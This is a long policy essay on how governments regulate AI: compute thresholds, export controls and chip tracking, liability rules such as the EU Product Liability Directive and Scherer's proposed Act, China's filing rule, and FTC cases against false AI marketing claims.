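A threshold for training compute places legal duties on the developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

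Most published estimates of training compute count only the final large run on raw text. The EU counts everything that improves the model before release, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training starts, officials can check it afterwards, and the thresholds spare students and small firms. Since compute is only a rough guide to danger, the article recommends using thresholds only to select models for closer examination and updating them regularly.

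President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

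As Ansari points out, neither government gave itself an independent way to check the developers' figures. An official who doubts a factory's figures on water pollution can take a sample from the pipe. The equivalent for AI would be checking the data centre's logs.

Cluster reporting rules apply to whoever owns the hardware. Biden's order required companies to report the location and total capacity of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and every site in the table above has several times as much. The reporting requirement lost its basis when Trump revoked the order. The closest equivalent in late 2026 is in Malaysia. The trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard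 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Many developers rent their chips, so the owner of a data centre may not be the developer using it. Identity checks address this by requiring cloud providers to establish who their customers are and who owns them, as banks must do. Providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use. It was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who are trying to fool it. A customer could also divide the work among several providers, none of which would see the total.

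Biden's order called for identity checks on foreign customers. Such checks have since returned indirectly, through export law. A supplier that sells advanced American chips to a foreign data centre must now find out who the centre's customers are. If the centre refuses to identify them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Katten.

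### Export controls

Export controls are the strongest instrument for regulating compute, because exporters must obtain a licence and the government can refuse it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by 2026 exporters needed licences to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, wherever they operated. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

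In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close it. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies from China or the other restricted countries. The department measures compute in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The limit is 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s. Under the worked example's assumptions, 750 H100s draw about a megawatt and would need more than fourteen months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

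Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres taken together. This removes the simplest way round it, though training spread over many sites raises harder problems. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Unless the buyer is an American company, exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diversion.

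The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removed the export control on model weights. American law again controls the hardware but not the weights, as the argument from excludability would suggest.

Scherer expected companies to move abroad when rules at home became too strict. A rule attached to the chips is much harder to escape, because it applies in every country and a company that leaves the United States still needs the chips. But the American government designed its export controls on chips to hold back a rival. They determine whose companies may use a great deal of compute, and no official examines whether the resulting model is safe. An American developer can train anything it likes on a million chips without an export licence.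 Because the controls were designed for a different purpose, they don't prove that compute can be regulated for safety.

By early December 2026, leaders of both houses of Congress had agreed to go further by attaching three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. None had yet become law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

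### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is one way for officials to track where chips go after they are sold. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip to a shared ledger, and auditors would check the ledger against the chips they found in data centers. Sastry and colleagues think each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge, and they consider it an open question how to add one cheaply. They worry less about unregistered "ghost chips", since hardly anyone could build a secret factory for chips of this quality.

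An international chip registry is still only a proposal. The closest existing system may be the American one for tracking radioactive sources, but the Memphis site alone must have several times as many chips as that system has items, even allowing for newer chips that each match several H100s in computing power. Car registries, however, handle millions of vehicles, and AI chips mostly stay in one place.

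Location verification uses a signal from a chip to check where it is. In the most demanding version, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method can show that a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia is not in Beijing, though it cannot give an address.

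The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's own staff told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman sponsoring the act, "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, by his account. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, according to the report. But at the end of November the company announced that certain foreign cloud firms would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for American government audits. This makes it difficult to argue that tracking is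 infeasible.

The Chip Security Act could also be satisfied without signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March 2026 that also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can put missing chips back in the racks or move incriminating ones out. An audit on a fixed date shows only whether the owner can assemble the right number of chips on that date.

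### The strictest version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has taken the idea furthest. In November 2025 its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require supervision. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor.

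The numbers are consistent with each other. At 35 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s would take about three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and more than five years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could do only a limited amount of computation in secret. But sixteen H100s are two servers that draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect. The treaty would therefore have to rely on a nearly complete register of chips, including those sold before it began.

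A treaty would also need ways to verify what the monitored chips were doing, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms it needs most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build a secure meter into their chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of these chips to be in use. He argues that the meter's seal need not be unbreakable as long as inspectors can tell when someone has broken it, the standard nuclear inspectors use.

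MIRI's researchers don't think limits on compute would be enough by themselves, because better algorithms would let developers get more from the permitted chips. Their proposed treaty would therefore also ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify. To work, this ban would have to stop the people Scherer described, who can do their research on a laptop in any country. No government has adopted the proposal.

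### Smuggling

The most obvious objection is chip smuggling, which has already happened on a large scale. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) that draws on NBC. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at about $26 billion per gigawatt. If the whole sum went on AI servers at that price, this one alleged scheme moved about 96 megawatts of computing equipment, twice what the worked example needs for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Smugglers probably charge more than the market price, which would lower the figure, but any undiscovered schemes would add to the total smuggled.

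The scheme would still amount to less than a tenth of the equipment at Colossus 2. Export controls can therefore keep a rival's largest clusters smaller than they would otherwise be, but they cannot keep a determined buyer below a fixed level such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Smuggled chips also need a building, cooling and electricity. If they are all in one place, the site is as visible as any other of its size, and the smuggling hides only how the owner got the chips. Dividing them among a dozen ordinary data centres hides them better but makes training harder.

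Smuggling does less damage to rules meant to monitor developers. A company that wants to sell its model in Europe has no reason to buy chips on the black market, since the EU does not restrict its purchases. It only has to report what it trained. Smuggling is a much bigger problem for a treaty like MIRI's, under which a single hidden cluster of a few thousand chips could break the ban.

In the longer run, the greater danger to compute regulation may come from export controls that work as intended. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build its own supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeds, a registry run with TSMC, Nvidia and ASML would no longer cover all the world's advanced chips, and neither would location checks. By using the industry's concentration against one another, governments may lose the chance to use it for safety.

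### Burden and surveillance

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the risks of their own proposals. A government that knows how much compute each company uses, and when, also knows a good deal about the companies' plans. Its records would attract spies, and officials who left to join a competitor would take that knowledge with them. Cloud customers may not want a provider to look closely at their work. Devices for switching chips off remotely would give hackers a new target. The power to decide who may use compute could help a government suppress dissent or a large company shut out competitors.

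The burden depends mostly on where lawmakers set the limits. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP affected no student, university laboratory or small start-up, because that much compute cost at least $100 million from a cloud provider in early 2024. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt small-scale and consumer hardware, reserve controls on compute for dangers serious enough to justify rules in advance, and periodically review which chips the controls cover. They also suggest that data centres could use encrypted logs to prove how much compute a run used without revealing the customer's data, though this technology is immature.

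The limits have been coming down, as Mueller would predict. Biden's order applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s and required only a report. The export rule of November 2026 starts at about 750 H100s and requires a licence, but only for customers from restricted countries. MIRI's treaty would start at 17 H100s. These rules have different purposes, and no single rule has been lowered from one number to the next. But chips improve every year, so a limit fixed in FLOP gradually applies to smaller companies even if officials never change it.

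The export rule's low limit already affects companies that don't train AI models. A data centre in Thailand must investigate who owns its customers, and its suppliers must keep the evidence. Holland & Knight warn that companies in Israel that design advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" designers and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. These burdens fall on firms that may have no connection with China, and a safety rule with the same low limit would impose similar ones. A rule that applied only above 100 megawatts would affect a few dozen companies, whose buildings are already visible from space.

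## The case for regulating release, sale and use

Rules on chips do little to prevent harm from small models. A program that fits on a laptop can recommend the wrong dose of a drug or turn down a good job applicant, but it usually hurts nobody until someone uses it. Other proposals therefore leave research alone and place legal duties on people who sell or operate AI systems. Courts can find a business more easily than a researcher working out of sight, because the business has to advertise, sign contracts and take payments.

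Rules on sales also still work if a company moves abroad, which was one of Scherer's worries about regulating research. The company will still want customers in the country it left, and that country can set conditions on serving them. Officials also find a finished system easier to judge than a research project, because it comes with instructions and a known group of buyers. Students and volunteers who sell nothing can keep experimenting, which is the freedom Mueller wants to protect. The main weakness of such rules is that they do little about harm a model causes before its developer releases it.

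### Scherer's proposed Act

Scherer ended his 2016 article with a proposal of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. It would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, and the agency could not ban a system for lacking it. Whether a system was certified would determine what an injured person had to prove in court.

If the system had a certificate, the claimant would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care in designing, making or operating it. If it had none, the companies that developed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable. Their liability would be joint and several, so the claimant could collect the full damages from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares.

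He would have an agency judge safety because a court considers one accident at a time and hears experts paid by each side. If a financial program made one disastrous investment, the trial would be about that investment, even if the program had earned its owner a good return overall. Courts would still establish what happened and divide the blame, which they do well.

A company that wanted a certificate would test its system and hand over the results, the complete source code and a description of the hardware and software it had used. Agency staff would run their own tests against published standards, which might cover the risk of physical injury, how well the system's goals match people's interests, and whether people can control it. They could limit a certificate to one setting, such as driving on roads, and offer a faster procedure to a company that wanted to use the same software in aircraft.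 A company would lose its protection if it sold the system to a distributor without forbidding modifications in the licence.

Research would stay exempt from strict liability as long as the developer tested the system in a closed environment. The agency would decide what counted as closed. Scherer suggests that it might rule out tests on networked computers, on systems that can move objects or use a 3D printer, and on systems above a certain level of computing power. Under the first rule, a company that tested an AI agent with internet access would lose the exemption. The last rule is a compute threshold, even though Scherer doubted that governments could regulate research directly.

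### One injury under both branches

Suppose a clinic uses a program to recommend insulin doses. A small developer wrote the program and a distributor sold it to the clinic. The program recommends far too high a dose, and a court values the patient's injuries at $2 million. The developer has $200,000 left, while the distributor and the clinic can both pay.

If the program has a certificate, the patient must show that somebody was careless. If she shows that the developer skipped a test any careful firm would have run, she wins against the developer but collects only $200,000, because the distributor and the clinic did nothing wrong. Scherer proposes a compensation fund for certified systems, but as he words it, the fund pays only when every company that developed or operated the system is insolvent. The clinic is solvent, so the patient is left $1.8 million short. Legislators could easily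 close this gap. It is harder to help a patient when the developer took every reasonable precaution and the program still failed in a way nobody expected, because she then recovers nothing from anyone.

If the program has no certificate, she needs to prove only that it caused her injuries. She sues the clinic, which she can find most easily, and collects the full $2 million. The clinic then sues the developer and the distributor. Suppose the court assigns 70 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 20 per cent to the distributor and 10 per cent to the clinic. The clinic recovers $400,000 from the distributor but only $200,000 from the developer, which has no more money. The clinic has therefore paid $1.4 million, seven times its own share. A clinic that understood this risk would probably buy only certified programs or ask the developer for proof of insurance, as the scheme intends.

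If the distributor altered the program after the agency certified it, the court would hold a pretrial hearing to determine when the program stopped matching its certificate. The developer would still be liable only for negligence, while the distributor and the clinic would be strictly liable.

This would be hard to apply to current AI products. Companies update their models often, and their customers train them further, so courts could spend a lot of time comparing versions. Scherer would also let victims of an uncertified system sue "any entity in the chain of development". Read literally, that phrase might include volunteers who write free machine-learning libraries, whose work he presumably did not want to discourage.

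Liability would deter a developer from risking a $2 million injury, but it does less to deter one from risking a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over. Scherer concedes that if AI could cause a catastrophe, the law might need something as strict as drug approval. He also mentions compulsory insurance and a "minimum wage" for AI systems that would build up enough money to cover their expected harm.

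No legislature has adopted the scheme, but parts of it have reappeared in later proposals. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit organisation Fathom, quoted in the American government-technology outlet MeriTalk, proposes an optional certificate that would count in a negligence case as evidence that the developer had met the standard of care. This is close to the proposed Act's provisions on certification, but without the strict liability that would push companies to apply for a certificate.

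The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, goes further than Scherer on strict liability. Its model bill for American states would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would cover development and training as well as release, whereas Scherer would exempt closed testing. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

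### Liability for defective software in Europe

The European Union has extended its strict liability rule for products to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law, the legislators state that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

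The insulin patient would have to prove more in Europe than she would for an uncertified program under Scherer's Act, because she would need to show a defect as well as an injury and a link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But the directive would help her with evidence. Once her claim looked plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose what it knew, and if the developer refused, the court would presume that the program was defective. The court would also have to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made it excessively hard to prove and she showed that it was likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions. These rules help with opacity because she would not need to explain how the model reached its recommendation.

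According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. However, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers admit that nobody can fully predict a large language model's behaviour, so both provisions seem to apply to them, and courts will have to decide which one prevails.

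If the developer were in Canada, the patient could sue its authorised representative in the Union as well as the importer, whom she could already sue under the old law. If several companies were liable, she could claim full compensation from any of them, and none could exclude its liability to her by contract. A developer that can still update the program cannot avoid liability by arguing that a software defect arose after the sale. The clinic would not be liable under the directive because it only used the program, but she could sue it for negligence under national law.

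The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market. If a company sells a product containing a defective free component, the company is liable rather than the volunteers who wrote the component, such as the contributors to scikit-learn. This is a clear example of the market-based approach, which regulates the sale of a product instead of the dispersed work that went into it.

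However, a free download is not automatically exempt. Under the recitals, software counts as commercial if the supplier asks for personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive also covers products supplied free as part of a business. A large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services may well be covered, but no court has decided this.

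The largest limitation is the type of harm covered. A person can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Businesses cannot claim, and purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the result for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a customer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. The bank JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

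A second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who favours new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, writes that the debate also concerns who should pay for harm during testing, before any commercial release.

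Italy has acted on AI liability ahead of the rest of the EU. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets anyone harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly and ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. The decree also creates a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut.

EU countries are unevenly prepared for the new Product Liability Directive. Germany has made considerable progress and Spain is at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The Irish government had not published a draft law by early December, only days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules will continue to cover older products for about ten years, so nobody will know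 for some time how well the new rules work.

Outside the Union, courts and legislators are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In England and Wales, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that it should, but the final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). In the United States, a federal court let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the app could be a product because the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

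American claimants face another obstacle. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that since 1998 influential guidance for judges has favoured weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Several bills would settle some of these questions. The *AI LEAD Act*, which US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would set federal liability standards for AI products and extend liability to companies that substantially alter or misuse them. Maryland's *House Bill 712* (2026) would in some circumstances let a victim sue the company that used a system instead of its developer. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would classify frontier models as products and make companies along the supply chain jointly and severally liable.

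### Placing on the market under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, and most of them also begin when a product reaches the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A chatbot counts even if it is free. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers a Californian company with European customers. It also covers a system that stays abroad if people use its output in the Union.

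The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. The main exception is that a developer may have to notify the Commission about a very large model while still training it.

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The insulin developer would be a provider and the clinic a deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither.

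The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, document the design, enable human oversight and, before selling the system, assess whether it meets the legal requirements. Providers of most stand-alone systems may do this assessment themselves. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious problems. A distributor or deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. Scherer's proposal would have needed a court hearing to establish who had changed the product, but the Act assigns the duty in advance.

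Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's bans on manipulative AI, social scoring and some other practices have applied since February 2025. New bans on systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

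General-purpose models have their own rules because their providers cannot list every use in advance. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to correct the problem, restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the Digital Omnibus gave more powers to the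 AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

This goes well beyond the agency that Scherer proposed, which could not have banned anything. It also gives the Commission a reason to act before anyone has traced an injury to a particular application. The provider of a hosted model can comply within hours by blocking European customers, but a provider that has published the weights cannot recall them.

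### China's filing rule

Chinese regulators intervene before a service reaches the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so the requirement works much more like a licence than a filing. The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so research is exempt, as it is in Europe.

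A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The company must test its model on at least 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

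By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted filings for 302 services. Another 105 applications needed only to register with a local office because they used a model that already had a filing. Officials can therefore examine a model once instead of examining it again for each application built on it.

China's system shows that a government can require official acceptance before public release without stopping a large industry from growing. It is weaker evidence that such a rule makes AI safe, because much of the testing concerns political content, and a model that passes those tests can still recommend the wrong dose of insulin.

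### App stores, cloud hosts and sites for model weights

Some sellers are hard to find even though they trade openly. A two-person company may sell an app in thirty countries without an office in any of them. The app store that lists it has offices and lawyers and controls the payments, so legislators have given intermediaries such as app stores some of the work of enforcing the rules.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces, except the smallest, to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader may sell to consumers. The product liability directive gives platforms another reason to keep good records. An injured consumer can ask a platform to name a liable business in the Union or the company that supplied the product, and a platform that fails to do so within a month can become liable itself. But Eversheds Sutherland's *Same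 Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that this applies only if the platform presented the product in a way that would make a consumer think it came from the platform. An app store that clearly displays the developer's name may therefore avoid this liability.

Since September 2025, Chinese app stores have had to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check the developer's documents on how it labels that content.

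Cloud companies usually know less about what their customers are doing. The AI Act leaves their liability to the Digital Services Act, under which a host is not responsible for illegal material until it learns of it, and must then act quickly. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. A stricter rule would face the same objection as close supervision of computing power, that it would make cloud companies inspect their customers' private data. A cloud company that sells a model under its own brand, however, may count as the provider.

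Sites that host model weights have the lightest duties. Hugging Face, the largest, stores models uploaded by others and, like other hosts, must deal with complaints about illegal content. Commercial pressure has sometimes achieved more than the law. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. The ban made these models harder to find but did not affect copies users had already downloaded.

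### Regulating uses or models

Some people think the law should focus on what people do with AI models and pay little attention to the models themselves. Face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone is almost harmless, but the same software in a police camera can track protesters. On this use-based view, risk comes from the application, so the regulators who already supervise medicine, banking or transport should deal with AI in their own fields. Medical regulators know what a dangerous dose looks like, and a ban on discriminatory hiring works equally well whether an employer uses a neural network or a spreadsheet. The British government took this position in its 2023 white paper on AI, and Mueller similarly prefers rules on specific applications.

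The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This works for a program that recommends insulin doses. But by the time legislators finished the Act in 2024, millions of people were using ChatGPT to write letters, correct software and ask about their symptoms. A model like this has no single purpose for a provider to specify, so legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

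The main argument for regulating these models directly is that nobody can police all their uses. If a model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, a thousand companies that build products on it must each find the problem and filter the answers. Most of them did not train the model and may be unable to change it, but the developer can correct the fault once for all of them. Rules on use also work only if officials can find the user. A hospital or bank will comply because it could lose its licence, but a fraudster does not register his application, and the company whose model he uses may be the only one able to notice what he is doing.

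Defenders of the use-based approach reply that a developer cannot know what every user needs. An error rate acceptable in a recipe app could kill someone in a clinic, and only the clinic and the company that built its software can test the system on realistic patients. They are right, and duties on developers cannot replace those tests. Their argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because the person responsible for the application wants to cause the harm.

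The AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and specific uses of AI, but the chapter on models, which legislators added late, took effect before most of the duties that depend on use. The Commission can already order a general-purpose model off the European market, while the duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. Until then, applicants whom such software wrongly rejects must rely on older discrimination laws and data protection law. The new product liability directive does not provide compensation for discrimination.

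## The case for regulating what sellers claim

A company can keep its code, staff and computers out of sight, but it has to tell customers what its product does. An advertisement is public and dated, and it normally identifies the seller. An official who doubts it can keep a copy and buy the product to test it. This makes claims a useful target for regulating the small sellers that compute rules miss, since even a two-person company needs customers. Lawmakers can base a product's legal duties on what its seller claims, punish false claims, or ban certain claims.

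### Claims that decide legal status

Whether the EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The definition of that term in the European Commission's *Article 3* takes into account the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements", so a slogan on a website can help determine whether a product is high-risk.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for drafting letters, planning holidays and answering general questions. The chatbot is not high-risk, and the company's main duty is to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The company then adds the line "Describe your symptoms and get a diagnosis in a minute" to its website. This gives the chatbot a medical purpose without any change to the software. Under European medical-device law, a product's purpose also depends partly on its sales material. Software meant for diagnosis counts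 as a medical device, which an independent body usually has to examine before sale.

The AI Act's high-risk category covers products under existing safety legislation and a list of sensitive sectors, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, so the chatbot would normally fall into that category too. The company would need clinical evidence, a risk management system and a way for people to oversee the chatbot. The device rules would apply immediately, and the AI Act's duties would apply from August 2028. If the company had offered to rank job applicants instead, the chatbot would have been high-risk under the list of sectors.

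American medical device law works in a similar way. Whether federal device requirements apply to a health chatbot can depend on its intended use and what it does, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

A reseller can change the legal status of another company's chatbot without changing its code. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists a new name or a changed purpose, along with substantial technical changes, as modifications that affect a company's duties. A firm that buys access to a general chatbot and sells it as a diagnostic tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

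Sellers can use the same rule to stay out of the high-risk category. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance, cited in CEE Legal Matters, thinks the provider of a general-purpose system could argue that it did not design the system for any high-risk use. The argument would fail if the provider's own documents mentioned such uses. A careful company will therefore avoid mentioning health uses in its brochures. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that several law firms drew the same lesson about marketing language from the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

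Customers may ask for a diagnosis anyway. A 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, found that about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for information about their physical or mental health in the past year, according to TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*. Most of them presumably used general products. The AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it requires providers to plan for it only if their systems are already high-risk. A company can know that thousands of people a day ask its chatbot about chest pain and still have none of the high-risk duties, as long as it does not invite such questions.

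### False claims

The main American law against false claims is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. In a deception case, the FTC does not have to explain how a model works or prove that the model injured anyone. It compares what the seller said with what the customer got.

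In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that three of them were familiar business-opportunity schemes with AI added to the sales pitch. Another company, DoNotPay, had sold its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence.

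The agency kept bringing such cases after the administration changed in January 2025. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025, many about claims made to other businesses.

Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company in Georgia, offered local businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox and two smaller firms said that the service picked up conversations from smart devices in the homes of people who had opted in, and used them to aim advertisements at the right neighbourhoods. In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and did not place the advertisements accurately, and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. It also alleged that they counted anyone who had clicked through an app's terms of service as having opted in.

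Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, all of it to compensate the businesses that had bought the service. The orders bar the firms from misrepresenting their marketing services, their use of voice data or their ability to target specific locations. Each breach of a final order can cost up to $53,088. The FTC made the orders final on 27 August 2026. Because the companies settled, no court tested the allegations.

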